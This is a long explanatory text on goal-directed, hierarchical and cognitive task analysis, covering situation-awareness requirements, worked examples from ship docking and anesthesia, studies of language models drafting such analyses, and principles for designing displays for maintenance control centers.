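In step 8, the team validates the chart by sending it to a larger group of experts, with instructions for reading it, and asking them to find errors and omissions. Some will say they never pursue a certain goal or use a certain piece of information. The team should keep the entry if other experts do use or pursue it, because those who don't may never have been in a situation that calls for it.

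The team can also watch experienced operators at work, on the job or in a simulator, and try to match what they say and do to the chart. If an operator looks for information that the chart doesn't contain, the team asks why and adds it if necessary.

Observation is a valuable check because experts may be too agreeable when they review a chart, whereas an operator who searches for missing information during a task isn't trying to please anyone. Hoffman warns that people who see a researcher's model of their reasoning may respond with "just-so stories" influenced by the model, perhaps to please the interviewer. His warning is about models of reasoning, but a neat chart of someone's goals could easily have the same effect.

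### A worked branch: turning a ship into its berth

*Goal-Directed Task Analysis for Situation Awareness Requirements During Ship Docking* (Haffaci, Massicotte and Doyon-Poulin, 2021) analyzes one difficult maneuver on the Saint Lawrence River in Quebec, where a local pilot has to take charge of incoming ships. The maneuver is docking at Wharf 16 in Trois-Rivières, which is at right angles to the river. A ship has to turn 90 degrees into a basin to reach the wharf, and it needs tugboats if it is longer than the wharf.

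The team interviewed eight pilots with an average of 13.9 years' experience, all licensed for ships more than 210 meters long. Each video interview lasted one to two hours. Pilots first summarized the maneuver, and the team took the pilots' main goals from these summaries. The pilots then described a recording of a docking, shown alongside navigation maps, and answered questions about it. Finally, they commented on a draft of the GDTA. The finished analysis has eight main goals, 50 subgoals and decisions, and 116 information requirements (80 at Level 1, 26 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 3).

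The overall goal is to dock safely without unreasonable delay. The sixth main goal is to make the turn in the basin according to the chosen approach, and subgoal 6.2 is to carry out the turn itself. The table gives the requirements for 6.2, with some wording simplified.

| Level | What the pilot needs to know to make the turn |
|---|---|
| 3, projection | Expected speed over the ground at the turn; expected position at the turn; how far and how fast the ship will rotate |
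| 2, comprehension | Effect of outside conditions on drift and on the extent of the turn; effect of the ship's performance and characteristics on its rate of turn; effect of speed over the ground on the turn; difference between current and desired speed; how well engine power can correct that difference |
| 1, perception | Force and direction of the river's flow; force and direction of the wind; the ship's maneuverability; current and desired position; current and desired speed over the ground; steering wheel; engine power |

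Haffaci and colleagues list no decision for this subgoal, but "How will the ship move as it turns?" would fit all three projections. To answer it, the pilot has to anticipate where the ship will be. That depends on how far the river and the wind will push it off its path, which depends on the force and direction of each. An interviewer could also have found this chain by starting with what the pilot watches. A pilot might say that they watch the flow of the river. If asked why, they would explain that it carries the ship sideways during the turn, and if asked why that matters, they would talk about where the ship will end up.

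A second chain concerns speed. The pilot needs the ship's current speed over the ground, which is its speed relative to the riverbed, and the speed it should have. The difference between them and the engine's ability to correct it are both Level 2 requirements. From these, the pilot can predict the ship's speed at the turn. Haffaci and colleagues don't connect individual entries this way, so both chains are inferences from the entries' wording. A chart that recorded the connections would help a designer decide which data belong together.

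The study also found that pilots coming downstream use two strategies. In the traditional one, they pass the wharf and turn the ship 180 degrees to face upstream. In the other, they turn the ship across the river to face the dock while a tugboat stops it from drifting. Larger and heavier ships benefit from the second method because they may not turn fast enough for the first, but pilots prefer the traditional method when the wind or current is stronger. An analyst describing the pilots' actions would have to treat the two strategies separately. But Haffaci and colleagues report that the main goals and information requirements were similar for all the pilots, as one would hope from an analysis based on goals.

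### How a poor analysis looks

The docking study is careful in many ways, but parts of it break Jones and Endsley's rules. Subgoal 6.1, the first under the turn, is to determine where to start it. Its only requirements are visual exploration, the electronic chart system and feedback from the officer at the bow, which are all sources of information. A designer can learn from them where pilots look now, but not what they are looking for. An interviewer who asked what the officer at the bow tells the pilot might have got an answer such as "how close we are to the corner of the wharf", which a designer could provide in several ways. "Steering wheel", listed under 6.2, has a similar fault, since the pilot presumably needs to know the position of the rudder. Subgoal 6.1 also has no requirements above Level 1, although choosing where to start a turn surely involves predicting where it will end.

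Some of the eight main goals look like tasks or stages. "Moor the tugs to the vessel" is a physical task, and the list follows the docking from planning to final position. The fifth goal, a 180-degree turn to face the current, seems to belong only to the traditional strategy, though the team found that both groups of pilots had similar goals. The goals may resemble tasks because, before the interviews, the team and an expert had broken the docking down by hierarchical task analysis, which describes a job as a structure of tasks. That may have shaped how the team later sorted the pilots' answers.

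If a chart's main goals are "monitor the radar", "manage the alarm page" and "use the planning screen", the analyst has renamed the current screens as goals, and the new interface will probably resemble the old one. A reviewer can test each goal by imagining the job with entirely different equipment. Anyone bringing a ship into port would still need to avoid other vessels, but might no longer have a radar screen to monitor.

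A chart can also consist almost entirely of Level 1 requirements, which makes it a list of sensor readings for the operator to combine. Some imbalance is normal, because one judgment often depends on several readings. In the docking study, 69 percent of the requirements are at Level 1 and 9 percent at Level 3. A single decision with nothing above Level 1 is therefore more informative than the proportion for the whole chart. It usually means that nobody asked the expert why they needed the data.

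Another mistake is to treat one expert's habits as requirements of the job. If the analyst had interviewed only the forecaster who counted floors, the analyst might have listed a view of downtown as a requirement. Interviewing more people helps, but only if they differ in relevant ways. Haffaci and colleagues point out that all their pilots were highly experienced, and that less experienced pilots may pay attention to different things. But if the analyst keeps every entry that some experts use, the chart tends to grow with each interview. Putting all of it on the screen could cause data overload, so it helps to record how many experts mentioned each requirement and in what circumstances.

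Finally, the procedure has no clear stopping rule. Jones and Endsley tell analysts to continue until the chart is comprehensive, but an analyst can't see what is still missing. Analysts can reasonably track how much each interview changes the chart instead, and stop interviewing when two or three in a row add no new goals or decisions. Observation can then reveal things the experts didn't think to mention. The pandemic prevented Haffaci and colleagues from observing dockings, and they acknowledge that pilots working from memory may have left out knowledge they use but don't put into words.

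### How much the method leaves to the analyst

Jones and Endsley admit that a GDTA can involve "a fair degree of subjectivity" from both analysts and experts, and add that all such methods have this problem. In a 2021 doctoral thesis from Montreal, *A Systematic Method to Perform Goal Directed Task Analysis*, Nasser-Dine argues that the subjectivity comes partly from the method's instructions. Nasser-Dine and two colleagues reviewed 87 papers on GDTA published between 1993 and 2019, and found none that explained how to assign requirements to the three levels.

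The results were sometimes inconsistent. An analysis of an army platoon leader's work put "enemy strength" at Level 2 and "enemy combat power" at Level 3 without explaining the difference. An air traffic control analysis that Endsley co-wrote put "projected time in airspace" at Level 2, although projections belong at Level 3 by her own definition. It also put "fuel sufficiency" at Level 2, which may be right if the phrase means comparing the fuel on board with a known requirement, but not if it means predicting how much the aircraft will burn.

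Jones and Endsley would not be very troubled by this, because they tell analysts not to worry too much about the levels, which they regard mainly as an aid to thinking about how people use information. They give the example of the separation between two aircraft, which is a Level 2 requirement when it means the distance now and a Level 3 requirement when it means the distance later. Their advice is sensible during interviews, because leaving out a requirement does more harm than putting it at the wrong level. Nasser-Dine replies that the level affects what designers do later. Nasser-Dine's thesis cites the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who argued that a failure of perception calls for better alerts, while a failure of projection calls for displays that predict.

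Nasser-Dine's remedy takes its definitions from ISO 15939, an international standard for measurement in systems and software engineering. A requirement belongs at Level 1 if its value does not depend on the operator's goal. A car's speed is at Level 1, even though it is calculated from distance and time, because it is the same for a driver and a pedestrian. Level 2 requirements are assessments of the present situation in light of a goal. For example, the same road may be safe to drive on but unsafe to cross on foot. Level 3 requirements are assessments of the future.

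The remedy also changes the order of work. After identifying goals, subgoals and decisions, the analyst asks what projections the operator needs for each decision, then what understanding those projections depend on, and finally what data the operator has to perceive. At each step, experts check the new list against the one before it. The new order is perhaps the most useful part of the proposal, because an analyst who starts with projections can't finish with only a list of readings. If Haffaci and colleagues had worked in this order, they would have had to ask what pilots need to predict when they choose where to start the turn.

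Nasser-Dine's definitions settle the level of an item more firmly than Jones and Endsley's, but sometimes assign a different level. Nasser-Dine puts the vertical separation between two aircraft at Level 1, because it is simply calculated from their altitudes and doesn't depend on a goal. Jones and Endsley put the present separation at Level 2. Teams therefore need to agree on one set of rules before they compare charts.

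There is little evidence that the remedy works. Nasser-Dine checked 15 published studies and found errors or ambiguities in five, but the thesis defines an error as a departure from its own definitions. The check therefore shows that the method can detect such departures, not that using it leads to a better chart or interface. Nasser-Dine acknowledges that no practitioner had tried the method on a real project.

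The thesis also did not test whether two analysts would produce the same chart from the same interviews, which would be the most direct measure of reliability. Researchers who label statements in interview transcripts often run a similar check and, according to Hoffman, typically look for at least 85 percent agreement between people working independently. A GDTA team could have two analysts separately draft one branch from the same transcript and compare the results before continuing. Requirements that only one analyst found would deserve more attention than disagreements about levels.

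### Drafting the analysis with a language model

Turning hours of interviews into a chart is slow, and researchers have begun to test language models on closely related tasks. *Generative Goal Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which GPT-4o turns interview transcripts into models of people's goals. GPT-4o writes the links between goals as code, because language models otherwise have trouble reasoning about such structures. The data came from 34 interviews in which students questioned other students about topics the interviewees knew. The method is similar to step 3, but a student discussing a familiar topic is a much easier subject than a pilot describing skills that are hard to put into words.

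Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, tested a chatbot that interviews people about what they need from a new system. It made about as many interviewing errors as human interviewers, drew out a large share of the requirements, and adapted its questions to the answers. The researchers expect it to be most useful when there are many people to interview. In a GDTA, that could make it practical to question a larger group in step 8, instead of sending them a chart that they may not read closely.

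One way researchers have checked such work is to have people and a model analyze the same material. In *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context*, ChatGPT 5 Pro and two human factors researchers with more than 20 years' experience separately analyzed interviews with five workers who had used a crane. They reached largely the same key findings. Five interviews about a single lifting task are a modest test, but the comparison is easy to copy. A GDTA team could use a model as the second analyst on a branch.

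Another check is expert review. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios about a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear plant. The model then wrote a human reliability analysis, which assesses how people might fail at a task. Two specialists in the method independently reviewed the result. They found coherent scenarios and substantial knowledge of the field, but the model had left out task analysis steps that the method requires. The document was otherwise convincing, so a reader who didn't know the method might not have noticed the omissions. Later models may well omit fewer steps.

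*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) lists faults to expect when a model drafts such an analysis without constraints, including unsupported assumptions about the plant, generic prose and conclusions that a reader can't trace to their source. In a GDTA, an unsupported assumption would be a plausible requirement that no expert had mentioned. Analysts can guard against this by attaching the supporting transcript passage to each requirement and marking any requirement without one as a question for the next interview. They should be especially careful about asking experts simply to approve a model's draft, since people inclined to agree with a rough chart may be even more inclined to agree with a polished one.

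## Choosing between goal-directed, hierarchical and cognitive task analysis

A GDTA chart leaves out the order in which people do their tasks, and experts may not think to mention cues they notice without effort. Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) can supply the order, because it breaks a job into operations and the rules for when to carry them out. The critical decision method can bring out the cues by reconstructing a real incident with the person who handled it. Like GDTA, it belongs to cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for studying the thinking behind skilled work.

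The differences between the three methods are easier to see in a hypothetical example. An anesthesiologist is looking after a patient in surgery whose blood pressure falls.

### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett, Keith Duncan and colleagues developed HTA in the 1960s to train people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. Time-and-motion studies, which list a worker's movements, were little help with jobs that were mostly monitoring and deciding. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) describes an operation as a goal with an input, an action and feedback. The input is the circumstance that activates the goal, and the feedback is the evidence that the person has reached it. One of the anesthesiologist's goals is to bring the mean blood pressure back above 65 millimeters of mercury. The input is a confirmed reading below that, the action is to inject a drug that narrows the blood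 vessels, and the feedback is a rise in pressure over the next few minutes.

Before drafting anything, the analyst decides what the analysis is for and agrees on the goals with managers, designers and operators. Annett suggests asking them what evidence would show that someone had attained a goal, and what would happen if they failed. The drafting itself is a loop, which the *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart*, taken from a textbook by Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty, sets out. The analyst states the overall goal, lists the operations under it, writes a plan for them, checks that the breakdown is adequate, and then decides whether each operation needs breaking down further. A first draft for the falling blood pressure might look like this:

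- 0. Restore adequate blood pressure. Plan: do 1. If the reading is real, do 2 and 3 together, then 4. If the pressure is still low, repeat from 2.
- 1. Confirm the reading.
- 2. Support the pressure. Plan: do 2.1, 2.2 or both, depending on the patient.
  - 2.1. Give fluid.
  - 2.2. Inject a drug that narrows the blood vessels.
- 3. Find the cause.
- 4. Treat the cause.

Beginners tend to neglect the plans, although plans are a good guide to likely errors. People forget steps in a long or rarely used sequence. They may apply the wrong rule where the plan contains a choice, and where it requires two operations at once, one may distract them from the other. Here, an anesthesiologist who is busy supporting the blood pressure may stop looking for the cause.

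In HTA, the analyst stops subdividing an operation when the probability of failure multiplied by the severity of its consequences is acceptably low. Usually nobody has measured either number, so the analyst has to estimate both. A cuff often gives a bad reading, but repeating it takes only a minute, so operation 1 can stay as it is. Anesthesiologists rarely pick up the wrong syringe, but the mistake could kill the patient, so the analyst would break operation 2.2 into choosing the drug, reading the label and checking the dose. The right level of detail also depends on the user. A training program for novices needs far more detail than a new display for experienced staff.

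Finally, the analyst takes the draft back to the people who agreed on the goals, identifies the operations that fail the stopping rule, and proposes remedies. Annett treats these remedies as hypotheses and regrets that analysts rarely, if ever, report testing them.

### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method while studying fire commanders. They proposed that experts under time pressure often recognize the kind of situation they are in and act on the first workable option without consciously comparing alternatives. People find it hard to explain how they recognize something, so the interviewer asks about one real incident.

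Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, look for incidents in which a less experienced person might have failed. They prefer incidents from the previous three months, but found that people still seemed to remember critical incidents well a year or more later. The expert tells the whole story with few interruptions, which establishes the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator. The interviewer then draws up a timeline. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide to a similar kind of interview from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), recommends that the timeline include what the person thought and perceived as well as physical events such as alarms.

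The interviewer then marks the decision points, the moments when the expert could have acted differently. An option the expert never considered still counts if a novice might have chosen it. At each point, the interviewer asks a set of questions called probes.

Suppose the anesthesiologist recalls a patient whose pressure fell soon after a dose of antibiotic. The anesthesiologist thought the anesthesia was too deep and reduced it, but the pressure kept falling. Then the ventilator had to push harder to fill the lungs, and the anesthesiologist realized that the patient was having a severe allergic reaction and gave epinephrine. The probes might produce these answers:

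| Probe | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What did you notice? | The lungs were getting harder to inflate |
| Goal shifts | When did your aim change? | When I stopped adjusting the anesthesia and started treating an allergy |
| Analogues | Did it remind you of an earlier case? | Yes, a patient who reacted to the same antibiotic |
| Hypotheticals | What if you had waited for another reading? | The heart might have stopped |
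| Novice mistakes | Where might a beginner go wrong? | By treating the pressure and never asking about the drugs |
| Desired data | What else would you have liked to know? | Exactly when the antibiotic went in |

Answers to the question about earlier cases can explain decisions that otherwise look odd. One fire commander moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street after its supports burned away, a hazard that a manual might not mention.

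Interviewers can adapt the probes to the project. Klein and MacGregor asked paramedics about the signs they used to recognize heart attacks, but left out questions about perceptual cues when interviewing specialists in management information systems. A team with little time can use Hoffman's interview about a recent case, which is an abbreviated version of the method.

### The same case as a GDTA

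A GDTA of this job might have the goal "Keep enough blood flowing to the patient's organs" and the decision "How will the patient's circulation respond to treatment?" Its requirements could include the following.

| Level | What the anesthesiologist needs to know |
|---|---|
| 3, projection | Expected blood pressure with and without treatment; expected further blood loss |
| 2, comprehension | Likely cause of the fall; whether the pressure is adequate for this patient; effect of treatment so far |
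| 1, perception | Current and usual blood pressure; heart rate; blood lost; pressure needed to fill the lungs; depth of anesthesia; drugs given, with doses and times |

A designer could start sketching a display from this table. It covers bleeding, which didn't come up in the allergy incident, and it includes the patient's usual blood pressure, which is missing from the HTA outline. But all the Level 1 entries look equally important. Only the incident interview shows that the pressure in the lungs changed an expert's mind, and that the time the antibiotic was given belongs next to the blood pressure trend. The GDTA also doesn't show that the anesthesiologist has to support the blood pressure and look for the cause at the same time, which is obvious from the HTA plan.

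In this example, HTA is weakest at operation 3, "Find the cause", which puts most of the difficult thinking into a single step. An analyst could break it down further, but would need to learn from experts how they tell the causes apart.

### Is task analysis too sequential and physical?

Endsley and Jones argue that traditional task analysis is too sequential and too focused on physical actions for work in which people keep switching goals. *Cognitive task analysis* (2006), a review of the field by other researchers, similarly describes traditional methods as sufficient for recording physical steps but often inadequate for capturing the thinking involved.

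Annett replies that HTA begins with goals rather than a list of activities because people may reach the same goal by different routes. He gives the example of a warship's anti-submarine team, whose work is hard to describe as either sequential or physical. To identify threats, the team has to scan for new contacts and classify existing ones at the same time. The analysis of each operation covers its goal, a measure of success and the teamwork it requires. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, likewise traces the method to a theory of performance. HTA's defenders have also used it to derive SA requirements, by asking what a person needs to know for each operation.

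The defenders are right about HTA as Annett defines it. The objection fits time-and-motion study much better, though it also fits a good deal of HTA as people practice it. Annett admits that it is "all too easy to think of operations simply as actions". He cites a survey by Ainsworth and Marshall in which only half the studies specified a stopping rule and only a minority reported their recommendations and how the analysts had arrived at them.

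The methods still prompt analysts to ask different questions. In HTA, analysts record the signal that starts an operation and the feedback that ends it. HTA has no standard place for what a person should understand or expect while there is nothing to do, which is often when people lose track of a situation. Flight 401's crew, for example, did not need to act on altitude as long as the autopilot held it. An HTA could include "monitor altitude" as an operation running in parallel with the others, but the analyst would have to think of it without prompting from the method. A GDTA analyst would probably identify altitude as a requirement by asking what the crew needs to know to keep the aircraft safe.

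How much an analysis depends on current technology is also partly the analyst's choice. An HTA for design work can stop before it specifies any equipment, at "Confirm the reading" rather than "Press the cuff button". GDTA's rules forbid mentioning equipment in goals, but analysts break them, as the docking study from Trois-Rivières showed.

### Cost and reliability

The table compares the methods on the points that usually decide a project.

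| | HTA | Critical decision method | GDTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Goals, actions, triggers and feedback | Cues, judgments and options in past incidents | Goals, decisions and information needs |
| Dependence on current technology | Varies with where the analyst stops | High, because the incidents involved existing equipment | Low if the goals are not tasks |
| Time and order | Sequences, choices and parallel work | The timeline of one incident | Left out |
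| Experts' time | Repeated interviews and reviews | At least one interview for each incident | Three to ten sessions of up to two hours, plus validation |
| Agreement between analysts | Little direct evidence | Depends on how analysts interpret each story | Little direct evidence; levels vary |
| Main uses | Procedures, training and error prediction | Training in expert judgment; choosing cues for displays | Displays and other support for awareness |

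HTA has a reputation for being slow. Annett describes an experiment in which Stanton and Stevenage gave nine engineering students up to four hours of training and practice in 11 methods, then had them evaluate a car radio and cassette player with each. HTA took the longest. It is also harder to learn than it looks. When Patrick, Gregov and Halliday asked students to analyze painting a door or making a cup of tea, most did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy. Better training helped but did not remove the problems. Students' results are a poor guide to what experienced analysts can do, but they are a good reason not to rely on a beginner's HTA.

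AHRQ's guide *Hierarchical Task Analysis* calls the method "primarily descriptive" and typically not directly useful for finding design solutions. Annett would object to the word "descriptive", since he defines analysis as a search for problems and remedies. But he agrees that HTA doesn't supply a set of solutions, and that these depend on the analyst.

The main limitation of the critical decision method is that each interview covers only one incident. Klein and MacGregor also describe their analysis of decision points as largely inferential, so two analysts could draw different conclusions from the same story. Interviewees' memories may also be wrong, even though people remember dramatic events vividly.

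All three methods usually depend on interviews, and experts can't report what they don't know they are doing. Annett recalls a case in which skilled operators were unsure which cues they used for an important decision. Researchers experimentally blocked some sources of information and found that the operators were unconsciously relying on the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. A display designed from interviews might have shown the product in great detail and left out the sound.

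### Studies that combined methods

*Using multiple cognitive task analysis methods for supervisory control interface design* (Kaber, Segall, Green and colleagues, 2006) combines GDTA with an abstraction hierarchy, a model of the equipment that links a system's purposes to its functions and physical parts. The researchers studied a laboratory at the University of Rostock where robots test marine compounds for possible use in medicines, while biopharmacologists program and supervise the process.

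A later paper, *Metaphor-Based Design of High-Throughput Screening Process Interfaces* (Kaber, Segall and Green, 2007), describes both analyses of the machine that puts barcodes on sample plates. The equipment model covered its paper feed, its thermal printing and the software functions for defining a code. The GDTA covered the operator's decisions, such as whether to print a new barcode or read an existing one. To make that decision, the operator needs to know whether the plate already has a barcode from its manufacturer or a client. This is a fact about the plate, so an analyst who modeled only the machine could easily have missed it. The GDTA alone couldn't show whether the machine and its software provided what the operator needed, and the team found the gaps by comparing the two analyses.

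The GDTA was unusual in having 25 high-level goals, where three to six is typical, and in listing 88 tasks under its 20 subgoals, with an average of 2.2 decisions per task. One task was to integrate the barcode machine into the process software, which Jones and Endsley would not accept as a goal. Kaber and colleagues could easily match such entries to the existing equipment, but this tied the analysis to that equipment.

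Experts evaluated the resulting redesigns in 2006. In the 2007 paper, novices did better with a new program for setting up tests than with the existing one. But the new program also presented each test like a cookbook recipe, which may account for much of the improvement. Nobody built a version from only one of the analyses, so the studies don't show how much the second analysis contributed.

In *Information abstraction visualization for human-robot interaction*, Humphrey (2009) studied a problem involving many more people, namely how emergency teams could use robots at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive incidents. Humphrey and J. A. Adams modified two methods, GDTA and cognitive work analysis, which starts from the constraints of the work rather than from one person's goals. They found that each method made up for weaknesses in the other, but both needed additions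 to handle so many specialized roles and to connect the results to design requirements.

Humphrey also developed a third technique, cognitive information flow analysis, to combine the results and track how information passes between people and changes. For example, a robot's operator may need every radiation reading, while the team leader needs only the edge of the dangerous area. Two separate GDTA charts could list both needs without showing that one person's work produces the information the other needs.

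The analyses informed two new ways of displaying information. In user tests, the one that selected the most useful information to show at each moment reduced mental workload and improved situation awareness and performance. As in the Rostock studies, users tested the finished displays, so the results are only indirect evidence for combining the analyses.

### Which method to use

The choice depends mostly on what the team has to produce. For a display that helps someone follow a changing situation, GDTA should be the main analysis, because its output is a list of what the person needs to know. HTA suits a procedure, a training course for beginners or a prediction of errors, since all three require the steps and their order. The critical decision method is best when performance depends on experience that people struggle to explain, or when dangerous events are rare.

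Combining methods makes sense when one of them leaves a specific question open. The combination that takes the least extra work is to begin each GDTA interview with a difficult recent case and add any cues it reveals to the requirements. If several people pass information to one another, the team should also chart who produces each item and who needs it. Once a design exists, an HTA of its riskiest operations can show where users might skip a step or have to do two things at once. If a team designing for awareness has time for only one of these additions, it should usually choose the incident interviews, because an analyst can still work out the steps from a prototype, but not the cues an expert uses without mentioning them.

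## Turning awareness requirements into a display

A finished GDTA lists what people need to know, but the designer still has to decide where each item goes on a screen and in what form. If the team is replacing an existing interface, it can start by checking how well that interface meets the requirements. Endsley and Jones work through such a redesign in their handbook for a maintenance control center (MCC), an FAA office that looks after the radars, radios and navigation aids that air traffic control depends on. *Situation Awareness in Airway Facilities* (Truitt and Ahlstrom, 2000) describes the work at the 42 centers then operating. Specialists monitor equipment remotely, switch to standby equipment, start generators, watch the weather and direct repair technicians.

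### Auditing an existing interface

For each requirement, the auditor asks how an operator would get the information in the middle of a real decision, and gives it one of four marks:

- Direct: the operator can read it, in the form they need, on the screen they are already using.
- Calculate: the data are on that screen, but the operator has to work out the answer.
- Scattered: the operator has to collect the information from other screens, systems or people.
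- Missing: the operator can't get it at all.

If an item needs both collecting and calculating, the auditor marks it as scattered, because scattering is usually the more serious problem. The table shows an invented audit of 20 requirements for one MCC decision, "Which outage should the technicians deal with first?"

| Level | Direct | Calculate | Scattered | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | Failed equipment; its location; time of failure; type of alarm; state of standby equipment; generator fuel and rate of use; weather | None | Technicians' locations; spare parts; planned maintenance | Age of each reading |
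| 2, comprehension | Official priority of the equipment | Length of the outage; how far a reading is outside its limits | Air traffic services affected; technicians who are free and qualified | Whether the standby equipment can carry the full load |
| 3, projection | None | When the generator will run out of fuel | When a technician could arrive | Effect on flights if the standby equipment also fails |
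| Total | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The interface directly meets 7 of the 11 Level 1 requirements, but only 1 of the 9 at Levels 2 and 3. Only three of the 12 unmet requirements need data that the center doesn't have, so adding sensors would leave most of them unmet. Software could calculate or collect the information for the other nine. For example, if a generator has 90 gallons of fuel at 21:00 and burns 15 an hour, the screen can show that it will run dry at 03:00.

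The tally counts every requirement equally, so the designer should also ask what would happen if the operator got each one wrong. Not knowing whether the standby equipment can carry the load could be far more serious than having to phone about spare parts. The auditor should watch experienced users look for each item, because a designer who knows where everything is will mark too many items as direct.

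### Six principles for the layout

Endsley's *The Role of Situation Awareness and Cognitive Engineering in Future Weapon Requirements* lists six general principles for designing the new screens. One is to organize information around goals, because a single decision usually draws on several systems. The Kansas City workstation that Truitt and Ahlstrom photographed had separate systems for monitoring, maintenance, event tracking, weather and paging. On a goal-based screen, a specialist could select a failed radar and see the affected services, the standby equipment, the local weather and the nearest qualified technicians together. Endsley points out that the designer has to provide the right data and turn it into something meaningful to the user, so moving all the old data onto one large display is not enough.

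Presenting Level 2 information directly saves people from working it out under pressure. The screen could show "43 volts, 2 below the limit" instead of only "43 volts". This would be particularly useful in an MCC, where specialists often lacked the technical expertise to recognize abnormal readings. But some designers replace the reading with a verdict, such as a green light for "healthy". The specialist then can't see that a value is close to its limit, or notice that it hasn't moved for hours because the sensor is stuck.

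Projection needs support because it is mentally taxing and hard for novices. Tests of new Space Shuttle displays provide some evidence that such support works. In the late 1990s NASA installed modern cockpit screens but kept display formats from the 1970s. It later developed new formats, and astronauts tried both the old and new ones in simulations. Westenhaver (2012), in *A Human Factors Evaluation of the Space Shuttle Cockpit Avionics Upgrade*, found that the new formats improved mental workload and situation awareness in all conditions, with larger gains during ascent than during the return to Earth. Westenhaver thought the predictive features of one ascent display probably caused this difference. The comparison can't confirm that, because NASA had also changed the colors, consolidated information and added pictures of the Shuttle's systems. NASA cancelled the upgrade in 2004 for budget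 reasons.

A prediction can mislead if the screen doesn't show the assumptions behind it. A generator may have enough fuel to run until 03:00 at its present load, but if the heating comes on at midnight, the fuel will run out sooner. "03:00 at present load" is therefore a better label than "03:00".

People working on one goal also need a rough picture of all their other goals, which Endsley calls global SA. In an MCC, the window for a failed radar might cover the regional map. A redesign could keep a strip along the top of the screen with one tile for each air traffic service. Designers can spoil this kind of overview by shrinking the map until nobody can read it, or by adding so much detail that the overview takes as long to study as the screens it summarizes.

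A specialist who notices a second problem must still be able to switch to it, so the interface should support both goal-driven and data-driven attention. If leaving a half-written outage report means losing it, the specialist will tend to finish the report first. In a better design, the tile for the failing service changes, clicking it once opens the problem, and the report stays as the specialist left it. A pop-up window over the report would force the specialist to switch even when the new problem is trivial.

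Finally, designers should emphasize the cues that show people they are in a different kind of situation. People recognize these situations through schemas, which are remembered patterns of how typical situations look and develop. Suppose a radio site loses its main channel and the specialist's goal is to get it repaired. If the standby channel then fails too, controllers may be unable to talk to aircraft, and warning the controllers becomes more urgent than the repair. This change is easy to miss in an event log that records both failures in identical lines, but "NO BACKUP" beside the name of the service would make it obvious. The common mistake is to emphasize what the software can easily detect instead of the cues that experts use. Emphasis also loses its effect when it is used on too many items, a familiar problem with alarms.

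### Testing redesigned displays

The handbook uses the MCC redesign to illustrate some of these principles, but no published test of the new screens seems to exist. In 2000 Truitt and Ahlstrom wrote that nobody had examined situation awareness in this environment, and they recommended starting with a pilot study.

Their report also suggests that better screens would have solved only part of the problem. In FAA studies of four centers, specialists spent 7 to 11 percent of their time looking at monitors that showed the current state of the system. The observers may have underestimated how much monitoring went on, since a specialist can keep an eye on a screen while doing something else. At six of the 21 centers another FAA team visited, specialists did no primary monitoring with the remote system and learned of outages when a controller or technician phoned. The team blamed a lack of training,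 unassigned responsibilities, a failure to tell specialists when a facility had been connected, and a lack of confidence in the data. A new layout would not have fixed the training or settled who was responsible for monitoring.

Better evidence comes from a redesign for AWACS, a US Air Force radar aircraft whose weapons directors guide fighters toward enemy aircraft. In *Designing for Performance*, Klinger, Andriole and colleagues (1993) interviewed weapons directors using the critical decision method and redesigned their workstation around the difficulties they described. The project took about ten months and cost about $300,000. Seventeen directors then used the old and new interfaces in simulated missions. A skilled director, who did not know which interface each director was using, rated their performance more than 25 percent higher with the new one. With the new interface, they kept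 enemy aircraft farther away, shot down more of them and fired fewer missiles that missed.

The directors had an average of 1,180 hours' experience with the old interface and only 4.5 hours' training on the new one, which makes the improvement more impressive. They felt their workload had increased, which Klinger and colleagues attribute to unfamiliarity. The company that designed the interface also ran the test, and one person gave the blind ratings. The study supports designing interfaces around the decisions experts make, but it didn't use GDTA or test Endsley's principles.

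### Showing uncertain, missing and old data

The MCC specialists had little confidence in their monitoring system and did not always know which facilities it covered. A display can help with both problems. A facility with no alarms may be healthy or unconnected, so the display should show which. The designer could use a gray tile labeled "not monitored" for an unconnected facility and keep the normal tile for one sending good readings.

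Knowing how much to trust a piece of information is itself an SA requirement. Endsley's example chart for military imagery analysts lists "confidence in information" as a separate entry under a decision, and another entry distinguishes current from archival information. An auditor can check these entries like any others.

Old data is most dangerous when it looks current. How quickly data becomes too old depends on how fast the thing it describes can change. A five-minute-old temperature reading for an equipment room may be good enough, but an airliner flying at 450 knots covers 37.5 nautical miles in that time. A display can show an object's last known position, the age of that position, and a circle covering everywhere the object could have reached since. If the original position was accurate to within *r* and the object's maximum speed is *v*, the circle's radius after time *t* is *r* +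 *vt*. A ship with a top speed of 12 knots, last seen ten minutes ago at an accurately known position, could be anywhere within 2 nautical miles of it. The growing circle also shows the user when it has become urgent to look again.

Combining data for Level 2 can hide uncertainty. If an assessment depends on three independent readings, each with a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 73 percent. When one reading is missing, the software can show the result as incomplete and name the missing input. It should not calculate the result from the other two without notice.

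Designers must also decide how precisely to show uncertainty. Suppose a generator has 70 minutes of fuel left and a technician will probably arrive in 60. The single estimate suggests there is enough time, but an arrival range of 40 to 90 minutes shows that the specialist may need another plan. Ranges on every number would clutter the screen, so they belong mainly where the uncertainty could change a decision.

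### Catching up after an interruption

An operator who returns to an accurate, up-to-date display after two minutes on the phone may still not see what has changed. People are bad at spotting changes that happen while a display is hidden, even by a brief blank screen. Psychologists call this change blindness. To find a change, people have to compare the current display with their memory of the old one, which usually contains few details. On a radar display, similar-looking symbols may also have moved, so the operator has to work out which is which.

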